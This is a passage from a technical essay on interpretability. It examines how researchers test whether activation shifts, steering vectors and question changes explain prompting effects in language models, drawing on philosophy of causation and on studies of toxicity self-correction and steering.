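Che and Li interpret the installation score as the degree to which a value suffices for the behaviour. They treat removal and rescue as evidence that the model uses the value, and take the larger of the two scores as the strength of that use. They set no threshold for passing, and they run the tests only when the natural contrast is clearly different from zero. The scores can exceed 1. If the output were 2a − b, installing a alone would give a score of 2, because b would not offset it.

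The same tests work on a direction. Researchers copy only the projection onto that direction and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. In the earlier two-dimensional example, adding 4.8 times the non-toxic direction to (2, 3) was an installation, because it gave the activation the same projection, 8.4, that it had under the instruction.

A direction can also score 1 on both tests even though it combines an entry that has no effect with an entry that the prompt never moves. One example is the direction halfway between b, which has no effect, and c, which the prompt never moves: (0, 0.71, 0.71). The prompt moves the activation 0.71 along this direction. Installing that projection without the prompt gives (0, 0.5, 0.5), and the output is 1. Removing it with the prompt present gives (1, 0.5, −0.5), and the output is 0.

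Che and Li cite Makelov and colleagues, who showed that editing part of an activation can switch on dormant pathways in this way. Makelov and colleagues found the problem inside feed-forward blocks and argued that it is less likely in the residual stream, where Che and Li make their edits. But Che and Li grant that setting the value along one direction to a natural one can still leave the whole activation in a state that no input produces. In the toy model, the warning sign is c, which is 0 in both ordinary runs but 0.5 and −0.5 after the edits. In a real model, researchers do not know in advance which entries to check.

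### Two copies of the same signal

Now replace a with two copies, a₁ and a₂, and let the prompt set both to 1. If either copy is enough, the output is the larger of the two. If the later layers need both, it is the smaller. If the copies simply add up, each contributes half. Testing a₁ by itself gives very different results in the three cases:

| How the copies combine | Installation of a₁ | Removal of a₁ | Rescue by a₁ |
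|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both are needed | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| They add up | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The rescue scores are for the case where an earlier edit sets both copies to 0. If the edit disrupted only a₁, the output of the model in which either copy is enough would not change, so there would be nothing to rescue. Che and Li take the larger of the removal and rescue scores because a value the model uses can score zero on one of them.

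Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that simple counterfactual tests systematically miss causes when more than one is sufficient for the effect. In his example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would break it. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so someone who removes one throw at a time will conclude that neither throw broke it. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Mueller expects it to matter more in neural networks than in daily life, because a layer contains many components working at once, and engineers can often prune a trained network without losing much performance.

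A related case is preemption, in which one cause keeps another from acting. Some language models have backup attention heads, which take over when researchers disable the heads that normally do a job. Mueller writes that disabling components one at a time would reveal the main head but not the backup. That seems right only if the backup does the job less well, because with a perfect backup, disabling the main head would not change the model's output.

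Mueller proposes disabling active components and injecting high activations into inactive ones, then counting a component as a cause if either edit has the expected effect. This test would identify a₁ as a cause in the model where either copy is enough. But it would also count c, which has a strong effect when injected with a high activation but plays no part in the prompting effect. To explain a prompting effect, researchers need to inject the value that the prompt produces, as installation does.

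It is unclear how often the problem arises. Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. He notes that effects usually add up, so each component's contribution is measurable. Redundancy is also less of a problem for Woodward's theory than for tests of one component at a time, because Woodward defines an effect relative to background circumstances. If a₂ is fixed at 0, changing a₁ does change the output.

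Mueller also warns that if B depends on A and C depends on B, C may still not depend on A. In one example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. Survival depended on ducking, and ducking depended on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, a prompt can move a direction that affects the output while also triggering something else that cancels the effect, and measuring the two links separately would not reveal the cancellation.

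Such chains do hold when all influence has to pass through the middle step. Mueller notes that the residual stream after a given layer is such a bottleneck. Copying the activations at every position in that layer from one run into another always reproduces the first run's next-token probabilities, so the layer as a whole gets perfect scores for any prompting effect. This is as uninformative as dividing the model into blocks of 24 layers. Researchers learn something from installation and removal only when they copy much less than the whole layer.

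### What a true causal claim explains

On Woodward's view, knowing that a direction makes a difference to the output already explains something. He and Ross write in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* that a causal explanation answers what-if-things-had-been-different questions. For example, Coulomb's law explains the electric field around a straight charged wire partly because it also gives the field for a wire bent into a loop. A man's birth control pills do not explain why he does not get pregnant, because he would not get pregnant without them either.

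The equation output = a + 2c passes this test because it gives the output that would have resulted if the prompt had moved a only half as far, and it correctly leaves out b. For a real model, an equivalent result would state how much less toxic the replies become for each unit of movement along a direction. A researcher with that result would know that a different amount of movement would have changed the replies, which the cosine between the shift and the direction cannot show.

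Causal claims can be better or worse, depending partly on the range over which they hold. Under Hooke's law, a spring's force is proportional to how far it is stretched, but the law fails when the stretch is too large. A claim about steering may also hold only for shifts within a certain range, and it helps explain a prompting effect only if the shift the prompt produces falls within that range. Woodward also compares causal relationships by their stability, specificity and proportionality.

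A relationship is stable if it still holds when background conditions change. For example, smoking causes lung cancer in people with many different diets. In the model where either copy is enough, the effect of a₁ is unstable because it disappears whenever a₂ is 1. A direction that lowers toxicity in film reviews but not in political arguments would also have an unstable effect.

A cause can be specific in two senses. In the first, many different values of the cause produce many different values of the effect, as different DNA sequences produce different RNA sequences. An entry that raises the output in proportion to its value is specific in this sense, but one that only switches the output on or off is not. In the second, a specific cause has few other effects. If pushing activations along a direction lowers toxicity but also shortens replies and spoils the grammar, the intervention is not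 specific in this sense.

Proportionality concerns how much detail the description of a cause includes. If a pigeon pecks at anything red, "the target was scarlet" is too narrow an explanation of a peck, because the pigeon would also have pecked at crimson. When either copy is enough, "a₁ was 1" is also too narrow, and "at least one copy was 1" is better. In the original toy model, "the activation moved by (1, 1, 0)" is too narrow because b makes no difference, so a shift of (1, 0, 0) would have had the same effect.

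Mechanists accept all this but also want to know how a cause produces its effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a randomised trial, which can establish that a drug causes recovery without showing how it works. Likewise, installing a direction in the model can show that the shift changes the output, but not which attention heads carried the instruction's influence to that position or what the later layers do with the result. The toy model's formula has the same gaps, because it leaves out the steps by which the prompt sets a.

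Mueller describes an experiment that filled one such gap. Earlier researchers had traced how the small language model Pythia 70M continues a numbered list, and had found a component in layer 3 that promotes the next number. They kept only components that affected the model's output, so their diagram did not show which components affected the one in layer 3. Mueller looked for those instead. He found that components that detect single numbers fed others that detect lists of numbers, and these fed others that detect increasing sequences.

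### Cause of the output or part of the process

Woodward's conditions identify causes, but mechanists want to know which things are parts of a mechanism. Under Craver's test, mutual manipulability, something inside a system is part of the mechanism for a behaviour if changing it changes the behaviour and changing the behaviour changes it. He meant this as sufficient evidence, not as a definition, so the test doesn't settle whether a component that meets only one of the two conditions is part of the mechanism.

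*Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (Craver, Glennan and Povich, 2021) illustrates the test with the roundworm *C. elegans*, which backs away from a touch on the head. Researchers can silence a sensory neuron and see whether the worm still reverses, stimulate the neuron and see whether the worm reverses without a touch, or touch the head and see whether the neuron fires.

Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter objected in 2016 that half of Craver's test makes no sense. That half requires intervening on the whole behaviour to see whether a part changes. But the worm's reversal consists of what its neurons and muscles do, so changing the reversal necessarily changes some of those parts at the same time. This breaks Woodward's rule that an intervention must not reach the effect by a route that bypasses the supposed cause. It would also make a whole the cause of its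 own parts, yet, as David Lewis pointed out, speaking a whole sentence does not cause someone to speak its first half.

Craver and colleagues reply that nobody in these experiments intervenes on the process as a whole. The researcher who touches the worm's head changes the input to the process, then records the neuron and the reversal. All three experiments therefore test the ordinary causal claims that the touch makes the neuron fire and that the firing contributes to the reversal. Together they show that the neuron lies causally between input and output, and Craver and colleagues argue that this is what makes it part of the mechanism.

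Craver and colleagues add a condition that is very important for steering. The activity that researchers produce in a part must be the same kind as the activity that the input produces, and the ranges of the two must overlap. Brushing a worm's head makes a particular neuron fire faster, and extreme stimulation can kill that neuron, but brushing the worm never does. Both causal links are real, but they hold at different firing rates. The same word can also describe different kinds of activity. A touch might "activate" a neuron in bursts, while an experimenter "activates" it with a steady train of pulses. Craver and colleagues call "activation" a filler term when it is used for both.

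The experiments on language models have the same structure. Recording the shift under a prompt corresponds to touching the worm and watching the neuron. Removing the shift corresponds to silencing the neuron, and installing it corresponds to stimulating the neuron at the rate that a touch produces. In the toy model, b passes only the recording test. The matching condition rules out steering c, because the prompt doesn't change c.

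Philosophers still disagree about whether "part of a mechanism" means anything beyond "causally in between". Harinen (2014), in *Mutual Manipulability and Causal Inbetweenness*, proposed an account on which some relations between the levels of a mechanism are causal. Craver and colleagues draw on his analysis of the experiments but deny that a part can cause the whole it belongs to. Baumgartner and Casini, in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, reject the claim that the new account keeps the spirit of Craver's original without its confusion. Researchers studying a prompting effect don't need to settle this disagreement, since they change the prompt and never need to intervene on the process as a whole.

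If a shift halfway through the layers passes the tests, it is therefore a cause of the output and a part of the process that leads from prompt to output, but not a cause of that whole process. Similarly, the rising phase of a nerve pulse causes the peak that follows but not the pulse that contains it. A shift like the one in b is an effect of the prompt, but it neither causes the output nor is part of the mechanism that produces it.

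### Matching the wording to the evidence

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims about models into three levels taken from Pearl. An associational claim about refusal is that certain activations correlate with refusing a request. An interventional claim is that replacing those activations changes how often the model refuses. A counterfactual claim is about a single case, such as the claim that a particular change to the activations would have made the model refuse a prompt that had tricked it into complying. Evidence for a claim at one level does not establish a claim at the next. Steering results, for example, are interventional. According to Joshi and colleagues, they show that steering along a direction can control a behaviour, but not that the model itself uses that direction as a variable.

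To test a claim at the counterfactual level, researchers can rerun a language model on the same prompt with the same random choices and one activation changed. Mueller wrote in 2024 that counterfactuals are easy to obtain in neural networks, but Joshi and colleagues call counterfactual guarantees exceptionally difficult to obtain in practice, and note that researchers must also specify what stays fixed. For example, the answer to "Would the model have refused without this head?" can depend on whether a backup head stays as it was or takes over.

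Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals, comparing the level of claim that each method could support with the level that the wording suggested. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5 per cent had wording that a reader could take as stronger than the evidence. Most of these were one level too high, typically because an interventional result was described as "the circuit" for a task. But 12.4 per cent of all scored claims were two levels too high, as when a paper showed that a concept was decodable and wrote that "the model encodes" it.

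These percentages depend heavily on how Joshi and colleagues coded the wording. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, made the main set of judgements under human oversight. When it repeated the task with a fixed prompt, the share fell to 41.9 per cent. Seven language models, including Claude Opus 4.5, all gave the same level to a claim's wording in only about a third of cases, and their overall agreement on wording was below the study's preset threshold. People checked 43 of the claims against the original papers and found that 84 per cent needed no correction.

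The coding rules also make no allowance for hedges, so "may encode" counts the same as "encodes". Reclassifying 12 claims that rested only on conventional phrases such as "the circuit" lowers the share to 47 per cent. The rules are also inconsistent about "encodes", which is classed as counterfactual in the coding guide but as associational in the paper's own checklist for researchers. Joshi and colleagues say that their figures concern how readers might interpret the wording and should not be cited as evidence that the underlying findings are unreliable.

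## An instruction to be less toxic

In *An Explanation of Intrinsic Self-Correction via Linear Representations and Latent Concepts*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2025) proposed a theory of how an instruction can get a model to improve its own text, and tested it on one model. Their later revised version, *Intrinsic Self-Correction in LLMs*, covers six models and includes a set of steering tests. They conclude there that the instruction itself works by steering the model's activations.

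### Four rounds of revision

The experiments used RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection of sentence openings for testing how readily models produce toxic text. The model completed an opening and then went through four rounds of revision, with the same instruction in each round. The instruction was to make the text either less toxic or more toxic, and each version had a strong and a weak wording. An automatic classifier scored the toxicity of every completion from 0 to 1.

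In the first round, strong instructions to detoxify lowered the average score by about 0.13 to 0.45, depending on the model. Strong instructions to make the text more toxic raised it by about 0.70 to 0.90.

In the single-model version, Lee and colleagues gave 500 openings to zephyr-7b-sft, a model with 7 billion weights, and most of the change came in the first round. One round of detoxifying lowered average toxicity from 0.138 to 0.078, and three more rounds lowered it only to 0.069. The opposite instruction raised it from 0.130 to 0.322 in one round and to 0.397 after four. The fall was modest partly because zephyr's developers had trained it for safety, so its first completions were already mild.

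### The theory behind the shift

Lee and colleagues assume that an instruction adds a combination of concept directions to the activation that determines the next word:

activation with the instruction = activation without it + λ₁ × direction 1 + λ₂ × direction 2 + …

Each λ gives the distance moved along one direction. They also assume that a movement along the non-toxic direction raises the logit of every non-toxic word by the same amount relative to every toxic word. If s is the total of these relative increases over all rounds, the softmax formula gives

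odds of a toxic next word = original odds × exp(−s)

A model that starts with a 20 per cent chance of a toxic word has odds of 0.25. When s is 2, the odds fall to 0.034 and the chance to 3.3 per cent. Lee and colleagues prove a weaker version of this result. In the same example, it guarantees a chance below 1 per cent only once s reaches 23.75, although by the exact formula about 3.2 is enough.

The derivation shows that a shift of this kind would lower toxicity, but it cannot show that real instructions produce such a shift, because the shift's effect on toxic words is one of its assumptions. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an instruction may change activations in more complicated ways than by adding a vector. They also assume that the words already written in a reply do not affect the activation behind the next word. This assumption matters for their later experiments, and they concede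 that it generally does not hold in practice.

### Opposite instructions, opposite shifts

In the six-model version, Lee and colleagues measured the shift by averaging activations over whole replies. For the first round:

prompt-induced shift = mean last-layer activation over the revised reply − mean last-layer activation over the original reply

They then calculated the cosine between this shift and toxicity vectors from different layers. In five of the six models, the shift aligned with the direction the instruction called for. The instruction lowered toxicity in the sixth model too, so either that model works differently or the measurement missed the relevant change.

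The evidence for their conclusion is stronger than a single correlation. The prompts for making text less toxic and more toxic are both instructions to evaluate the model's completion and rewrite it, and in the single-model version they follow nearly the same template, sentence by sentence. What they share cannot explain why toxicity falls with one and rises with the other. The shifts differed between the prompts in the same way as the toxicity scores. Lee and colleagues also added the toxicity vectors directly to the activations, and toxicity changed.

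The instruction moves activations along a direction, and moving them along that direction changes toxicity. Concluding from these findings that the instruction changes toxicity by moving activations requires that the movement Lee and colleagues recorded under the instruction be the same one they produced by steering.

### Measuring after the words have changed

Each of the two averages in the formula is taken over the words of a finished reply, and one reply is already less toxic than the other. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) warns against treating activations over a reply as an extension of those over a prompt, because activations over a reply also depend on the model's own words.

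In an extreme case, the instruction might change only the first word of a twenty-word reply, from an insult to an apology, and the model would then continue from either word as it normally does. The model chooses the first word using the activation at the position before it, but the average includes only the twenty activations after that choice. The average would still move in the non-toxic direction, because the model is now processing polite text and the direction comes from comparing polite text with toxic text.

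Researchers could measure how much of the alignment comes from the text alone by giving the model both replies without any instruction and recalculating the shift. If the cosine stays the same, the alignment reflects how the replies are worded and is not evidence of how the instruction produced them. Replies written under opposite instructions would also give opposite shifts in this control, since the instructions led to opposite kinds of text.

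A second experiment would keep the words of the response fixed and vary only the instruction. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) defines the effect of a prompt this way, as the difference between a response token's activation with and without the prompt. To isolate a single layer's contribution, it gives that layer the activations computed under the prompt, except at the prompt's own tokens, where it uses activations from a run without steering.

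Researchers can avoid the timing problem by measuring before the reply begins, at the position where *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) intervenes. Lee and colleagues did something similar in their first version. They subtracted the last-layer activation at the end of the previous reply from the one at the end of the new instruction. They then multiplied this shift by the output vector of each of the 100 most toxic and 100 least toxic tokens, which gives the change in each token's logit, and summed the changes in each group.

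| Instruction | Round | Average toxicity of the reply | Sum for the most toxic tokens | Sum for the least toxic tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less toxic | 1 | 0.078 | −9.5 | −8.8 |
| Less toxic | 2 | 0.071 | −4.3 | −0.2 |
| More toxic | 1 | 0.322 | 106.4 | −10.2 |
| More toxic | 2 | 0.367 | −20.9 | 0.7 |

In round 1, the instruction to be more toxic strongly raised the logits of toxic tokens before the model had written any of its revision. This is good evidence that the instruction does not act only through words already in the reply. The detoxifying instruction lowered the logits of both groups of tokens by nearly the same amount, yet toxicity then fell by 44 per cent.

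One possible reason is that the instruction told the model to put its sentence after the word "Completion:". A model that complied was about to write that word when the measurement was taken, and the choice of a toxic or harmless word came later. Measuring just after the colon would be better, since the text of the reply is still the same there with and without the instruction.

The result also depends heavily on the baseline. By round 2, the baseline was the end of a reply that was already toxic, and the instruction to be more toxic now lowered the logits of toxic tokens, even though the replies became slightly more toxic. Lee and colleagues write that alignment with toxicity alone does not seem to explain the later rounds.

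Even a well-timed measurement in the last layer would reveal little about the mechanism, because by that layer the model has finished computing the effect. To learn how the instruction produces the effect, researchers need to look at earlier layers.

### Steering early, aligning late

In the six-model version, adding a toxicity vector changed behaviour most in the early to middle layers, but the instruction's shift in the last layer aligned best with vectors from later layers. The vectors most similar to the instruction's shift were therefore not the ones that most affected the text.

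This mismatch does not refute Lee and colleagues, because later layers can turn movement along one direction into movement along another. Suppose an instruction moves a two-dimensional activation by (1, 0) in layer 10, and this causes a later layer to add (0, 5). The final shift is (1, 5), and its cosine with the original movement is only 0.20, even though that movement caused all of it. But we would also expect late alignment if the last layers simply reflect the words the model is writing, so the comparison across layers fits both explanations.

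To decide between them, researchers would measure the shift the instruction causes in a layer where steering works well, and compare it with the toxicity vector from that layer. They would then add the shift to a run without the instruction and see whether toxicity falls as much as it does under the instruction.

The installation is necessary even if the shift and the vector align perfectly in that layer. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) studied difference-of-means vectors for the outputs of single attention heads, in three models and five concepts. Some vectors were very good at separating texts with the concept from texts without it, yet adding them consistently suppressed the concept. One example was a vector for myopia, a preference for short-term rewards, in Olmo 3 7B.

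Torop and colleagues found that adding such an inverted vector made later heads that detect the concept respond more as if it were absent. They consider this a symptom of the inversion and do not claim that it explains the inversion. They studied attention heads and did not look at toxicity, so their result does not show that Lee and colleagues' vectors behave this way. But it does mean that a shift towards "non-toxic" activations is not by itself evidence of a push towards non-toxic text.

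### Keeping the instruction and removing the shift

Lee and colleagues ran no experiment that keeps the instruction but removes the shift. Steering shows that moving activations along the direction can change toxicity, but the instruction might change it through a different mechanism.

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) found a likely example while studying how models correct factual and mathematical errors. Most of the 14 models he tested often left an error such as "1 + 1 = 3" uncorrected in their own answer, but corrected the same error when it appeared in the user's message. For Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, Tsui averaged the difference in activations between the two situations. He then shifted the activation at the end of the model's own error towards its value for a user's error. The models generally corrected more errors as he increased the shift from one to three times the average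 difference.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error also worked, closing an average of 89 per cent of the gap across the 14 models. But it moved activations along Tsui's steering direction by only 0.09 times the average difference in Llama and 0.01 times in Qwen. Tsui concludes that "Wait" works through a nearly independent pathway, though he measured this in only one layer, so "Wait" could still affect the same process in later layers. Still, if he had tested only whether steering and "Wait" each improved correction, he would have had no reason to suspect two pathways.

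In the equivalent test for toxicity, researchers would run the model with the detoxifying instruction. At each position in the reply, they would remove the instruction's shift along the non-toxic direction by setting the activation's projection on that direction to its value for the same words without the instruction. They would then let the model continue and score the reply's toxicity. Suppose the instruction normally lowers average toxicity from 0.40 to 0.10, and removing the shift raises it to 0.16. The removal score is then 0.06 ÷ 0.30 = 0.2, so removing the shift undoes a fifth of the effect.

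If toxicity stayed at 0.10, the shift could be a by-product, or a second mechanism could produce the same score without it. Any large edit may also change the toxicity score by disrupting the model's writing, so researchers would need to repeat the test with an equally large edit along a random direction.

### Whether there is a single non-toxic direction

To add or remove a shift along the non-toxic direction, researchers must know which direction that is. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) points out that when a model has more concept directions than dimensions, different mixtures of concepts can give the same difference vector. Suppose that in two dimensions politeness lies along (1, 0), caution along (0, 1) and formality along (0.71, 0.71). A difference of (1, 1) could mean one unit each of politeness and caution, or 1.41 units of formality.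 An instruction that asks for "clear, respectful, and non-toxic" language could easily produce such a mixture.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that even successful steering cannot single out one direction. For a small push, the change in the logits is approximately

change in logits = J × push

where J is a matrix that gives the response of each logit to each entry of the activation. The null space of J is the set of pushes to which no logit responds. Adding a vector from the null space to a steering vector leaves its effect unchanged. If the null space contains anything besides zero, infinitely many vectors therefore steer the model equally well.

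In the earlier toy model, where output = a + 2c, adding (1, 0, 0) to the activation raises the output by 1, and so does adding (−1, 0, 1). The cosine between these two vectors is −0.71. The toy prompt moves the activation by (1, 1, 0), which has a cosine of 0.71 with the first vector and −0.5 with the second. Two vectors can therefore steer equally well even though one aligns with the prompt's shift and the other points away from it. If a real model behaves like this, Lee and colleagues' alignment results depend on which of many equally effective vectors their method finds.

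Venkatesh and Kurapath looked for this ambiguity in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, using five traits such as politeness and sentiment. For each trait they calculated a difference-of-means vector from 50 pairs of prompts. They then added a random vector at right angles to it and used classifiers to score the trait in the model's replies. They report Cohen's d, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores, and consider a value below 0.2 negligible. Across ten random vectors, d averaged 0.119 in Llama and 0.131 in Qwen.

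They also compared each difference-of-means vector with a vector along the direction in which activations vary most. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had a cosine of −0.54, but the scores they produced differed by a Cohen's d of only 0.19.

### How strong the evidence for ambiguity is

The small effects in the first experiment may only mean that the random vectors were too short to matter. They had a length of one, and a difference-of-means vector can be much longer. If the steering vector had a length of 10, adding a vector of length one at right angles would change its direction by less than 6 degrees.

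In an appendix, Venkatesh and Kurapath report adding random vectors that were as long as the steering vector and again at right angles to it. This changed the next-token logits 54 to 105 per cent as much as steering had. They still see this as support for their argument, because replacing the steering vector with a random one changed the logits even more.

But a replacement should have a larger effect anyway, because it removes the steering vector's effect as well as adding the random vector's. If the two effects are at right angles, their sizes combine by Pythagoras's theorem. For formality in Llama, steering changed the logits by 119 and adding the random vector changed them by 64, which gives √(119² + 64²) ≈ 135. The measured effect of the replacement was 137. The same calculation comes within 15 per cent of the measured value for all ten combinations of model and trait. So the comparison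 would have given the same result even if vectors at right angles to the steering vector were no more inert than any others.

The two interventions may still be similar in one trait, which is a weaker conclusion than that their outputs are identical. Venkatesh and Kurapath compare steering to a steady wind and the random vector to turbulence, which can carry similar energy without pushing in a consistent direction. A random vector could therefore change many logits but leave the average politeness of the replies about the same.

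Other results fit less well. When Venkatesh and Kurapath tried 50 random vectors one at a time, the average Cohen's d for sentiment was 0.27 in Llama and 0.29 in Qwen, both above their threshold. On one set of prompts, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. They attribute this to the greater variance of the classifier scores for these traits, but greater variance alone would make d smaller, because d is calculated by dividing by the standard deviation of the scores.

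Venkatesh and Kurapath's estimate that the null space takes up 86 to 94 per cent of the activation space is also indirect. They measured how activations vary over 200 prompts and counted the directions with almost no variation. But 200 activations, one per prompt, can vary along at most 199 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions, regardless of how the model uses the others. A direction with no variation can also have a large effect, like c in the toy model. They acknowledge that they did not directly verify that their estimated subspace matches the null space of J.

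The comparison between the two sentiment vectors has a different weakness. Cohen's d measures the difference between the two steered models, so it would also be small if neither vector affected sentiment. The result needs a comparison with the unsteered model.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* includes that comparison. For each of 36 behaviours, it derived seven steering vectors for Llama 2 7B Chat, one from each of seven kinds of prompt. The cosines between vectors from different kinds of prompt ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Compared with no steering, all seven kinds moved the model's answers in the intended direction on average, and by similar amounts. This is better evidence that quite different vectors can produce similar results. But the vectors often had different effects on individual questions, and for some pairs of prompt types the effects were negatively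 correlated. So two vectors that change the average by similar amounts can't be substituted for each other when explaining a particular reply.

Vectors that look different may also share the part that produces their effect. In the toy model, (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 1) both contain (0.2, 0, 0.4), which accounts for their whole effect, and the rest of each vector lies in the null space. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) found a similar overlap in real models, where refusal vectors with cosines of only 0.10 to 0.42 acted through largely the same components and shared many of their important entries.

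Researchers can look for the effective part directly. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) measures how strongly a model expresses a concept by the total probability of words that convey it. It then works backwards through the later layers to find the gradient, a vector that gives how much that probability responds to a small change in each entry of an activation. Each activation has only one gradient, so in this sense a single direction matters for toxicity. But the gradient can change from one context to the next, so a direction averaged over many texts may not exactly match the gradient for any of them.

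A prompting effect is also less ambiguous than steering, because the prompt produces a particular shift that researchers can measure. In the toy model, that shift is (1, 1, 0) and the gradient is (1, 0, 2). Their entry-by-entry product is (1, 0, 0), which assigns the whole effect to a. For the detoxifying instruction, researchers could do the same calculation with the shift in a middle layer, just before the first word of the revised sentence. The result would be accurate only if the shift is small enough for the later layers to respond in proportion. Researchers could check this by adding the shift to the layer and comparing the actual change in toxic words with the predicted one.

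## Asking a different question about the same text

Lee and colleagues compared activations over replies that already differed in wording. Cheng and Kriegeskorte avoid this problem in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026). They give a model the same story with two different questions, such as "What topic is this text about?" and "What emotion does this text express?", and record the activation at the last token of the input, before the model has written anything. Because the story is the same, any difference between the two recordings comes from the question. They then ask how complicated a mathematical rule must be to turn the first recording into the second.

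### The stories, images and models

Cheng and Kriegeskorte used three language models (OPT-2.7B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B) and three models that also accept images (BLIP-2, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B). One dataset has 1,920 short stories, 30 for each combination of eight emotions and eight topics, so a story's topic gives no clue to its emotion. Another has 1,440 passages in six writing styles on four topics, and a third has 1,247 texts that contain numbers. The image models received 1,600 pictures chosen for the emotions they evoke, 1,920 pictures in various artistic styles, and 1,000 everyday photographs. The two questions about the photographs were "Are there people in this image?" and "How many people are in this image?"

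Changing the question has little effect in the early layers, where the squared change is between 0.0001 and 0.01 of the activation's own squared length. This ratio grows to between 0.1 and 1 in the last layers, where items that share the attribute in the question also tend to lie close together. For example, stories with the same emotion form a group under the emotion question, but much less so under the topic question.

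### Five kinds of map

For each pair of questions and each layer, Cheng and Kriegeskorte fitted five maps from one set of activations to the other:

- **Shift:** add the same vector to every activation. The best vector is the difference between the two averages.
- **Rotation with uniform scaling:** also turn the whole cloud of activations, mirror it if that helps, and enlarge or shrink it by one factor. A standard calculation called orthogonal Procrustes finds the turn that brings matched points closest together.
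- **Scaling by axis:** keep the rotation but multiply each entry by its own factor, which least squares gives one entry at a time.
- **Linear mixing:** let each new entry be any weighted sum of all the old entries. Ridge regression finds the weights, with a penalty on large ones.
- **Nonlinear map:** train a small neural network with 512 hidden units to predict the new activation.

Each kind of map includes the one before it as a special case. A more flexible map will usually fit its own training data better, so they fitted each map on four fifths of the items and tested it on the rest, five times over:

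share explained = 1 − (squared error of the predictions ÷ squared change between the two questions)

They also ran the model on a held-out story with the topic question, replaced the activation at the last input token in one layer with the prediction from one of the five maps, and let the model answer. A keyword search then checked whether the answer was about emotion and whether it named the right emotion. For comparison, they inserted the activation the story produces with the emotion question at the same layer and position.

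The shift explained the largest share of the change for every type of question pair. Linear mixing added the next largest share, followed by rotation with uniform scaling. Scaling by axis and the nonlinear map each added about the same small amount. But linear mixing was the first map that nearly recovered the grouping the new question requires. It also brought answers closer to those given under the new question.

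### What a shift leaves in place

A shift can explain most of the change and none of the regrouping. Suppose that activations have two entries and that four stories lie at these points:

| Story | Topic question | After adding (3, 3) | Emotion question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career, joy | (2, 0.5) | (5, 3.5) | (3.5, 5) |
| Career, sadness | (2, −0.5) | (5, 2.5) | (3.5, 1) |
| Travel, joy | (−2, 0.5) | (1, 3.5) | (2.5, 5) |
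| Travel, sadness | (−2, −0.5) | (1, 2.5) | (2.5, 1) |

The squared changes from the topic question to the emotion question add up to 90. Adding (3, 3), the difference between the averages, leaves a squared error of 4.5 for each story, or 18 in total, so the shift explains 72 ÷ 90 = 80 per cent of the change. But it moves all the stories by the same amount, so the distances between them don't change. The two career stories are still 1 apart and the two joyful stories still 4 apart, whereas under the emotion question the career stories are 4 apart and the joyful stories are 1 apart.

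Rotation with uniform scaling cannot fix this, because it multiplies every distance by the same factor. At best, it shrinks the cloud here to 47 per cent of its size, which raises the share explained to 85 per cent but leaves the stories grouped by topic.

Scaling by axis works perfectly in this example because topic and emotion lie exactly along the two axes. It shrinks differences in the first entry to a quarter and multiplies differences in the second by four. If all the points, under both questions, are rotated by 45 degrees, each entry reflects topic and emotion equally. The best factor is then 0.47 for both entries, and the stories stay grouped by topic. Linear mixing still succeeds because it can combine the entries. With each entry measured from its average, the new first entry is 2.125 times the old first entry minus 1.875 times the old second, and the new second entry follows the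 same rule with the two swapped. In a real model, there is no general reason for topic and emotion to line up with single entries, so it is unsurprising that linear mixing does much better there too.

However, the linear map could succeed merely by detecting a story's emotion in its topic-question activation and returning the typical emotion-question activation for that emotion. For Llama-3-8B, the map has 4,096 × 4,096 weights, or about 17 million, and each fit used about 1,536 stories. This explanation is possible because, with ridge regression, every prediction is the average emotion-question activation plus a weighted mix of the training stories' departures from that average. Testing on held-out stories would not rule it out, because they have the same eight emotions.

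### Why the answer can still change

A shift can change the model's output about each story even though it leaves the distances between stories unchanged. The model processes one story at a time, and the computation in later layers depends on where that story's activation lies.

Suppose a later component subtracts 2 from the second entry and outputs the result, or 0 if the result is negative. Under the topic question the second entry is 0.5 or −0.5, so the component gives 0 for every story. After the shift it gives 1.5 for the joyful stories and 0.5 for the sad ones. Adding the same vector to every story has let the later layers use a difference in emotion that was already there. The shift does not exactly reproduce the effect of the emotion question, under which the component would give 3 for the joyful stories and 0 for the sad ones.

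The example answers Cheng and Kriegeskorte print in an appendix look much like this. In LLaVA-OneVision, they changed the activation under "Are there people in this image?" to resemble the one under "How many people are in this image?" For four of seven images, the shift gave the same count as the real counting activation ("two", "five", "four" and "one"). For two images without people, it left the answer at "no", and for the remaining image it gave "two" where the real activation gave "10". Linear mixing matched the real activation on all seven. In Qwen3-VL, the shift kept the yes-or-no form of the answer in all five printed examples, while linear mixing always produced the count.

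Since the shift is the same for every image, the different counts must depend on information about the image. That information could already be in the activation, or later attention heads could collect it from the image's own tokens. The examples that start from "What is 2+2?" help separate these possibilities. In those examples, the shift gave "two" for six of the seven images and "4" for the seventh, which was the right count but also the answer to the sum. If shifting the activation were enough for later heads to collect the count, the answers should have varied more.

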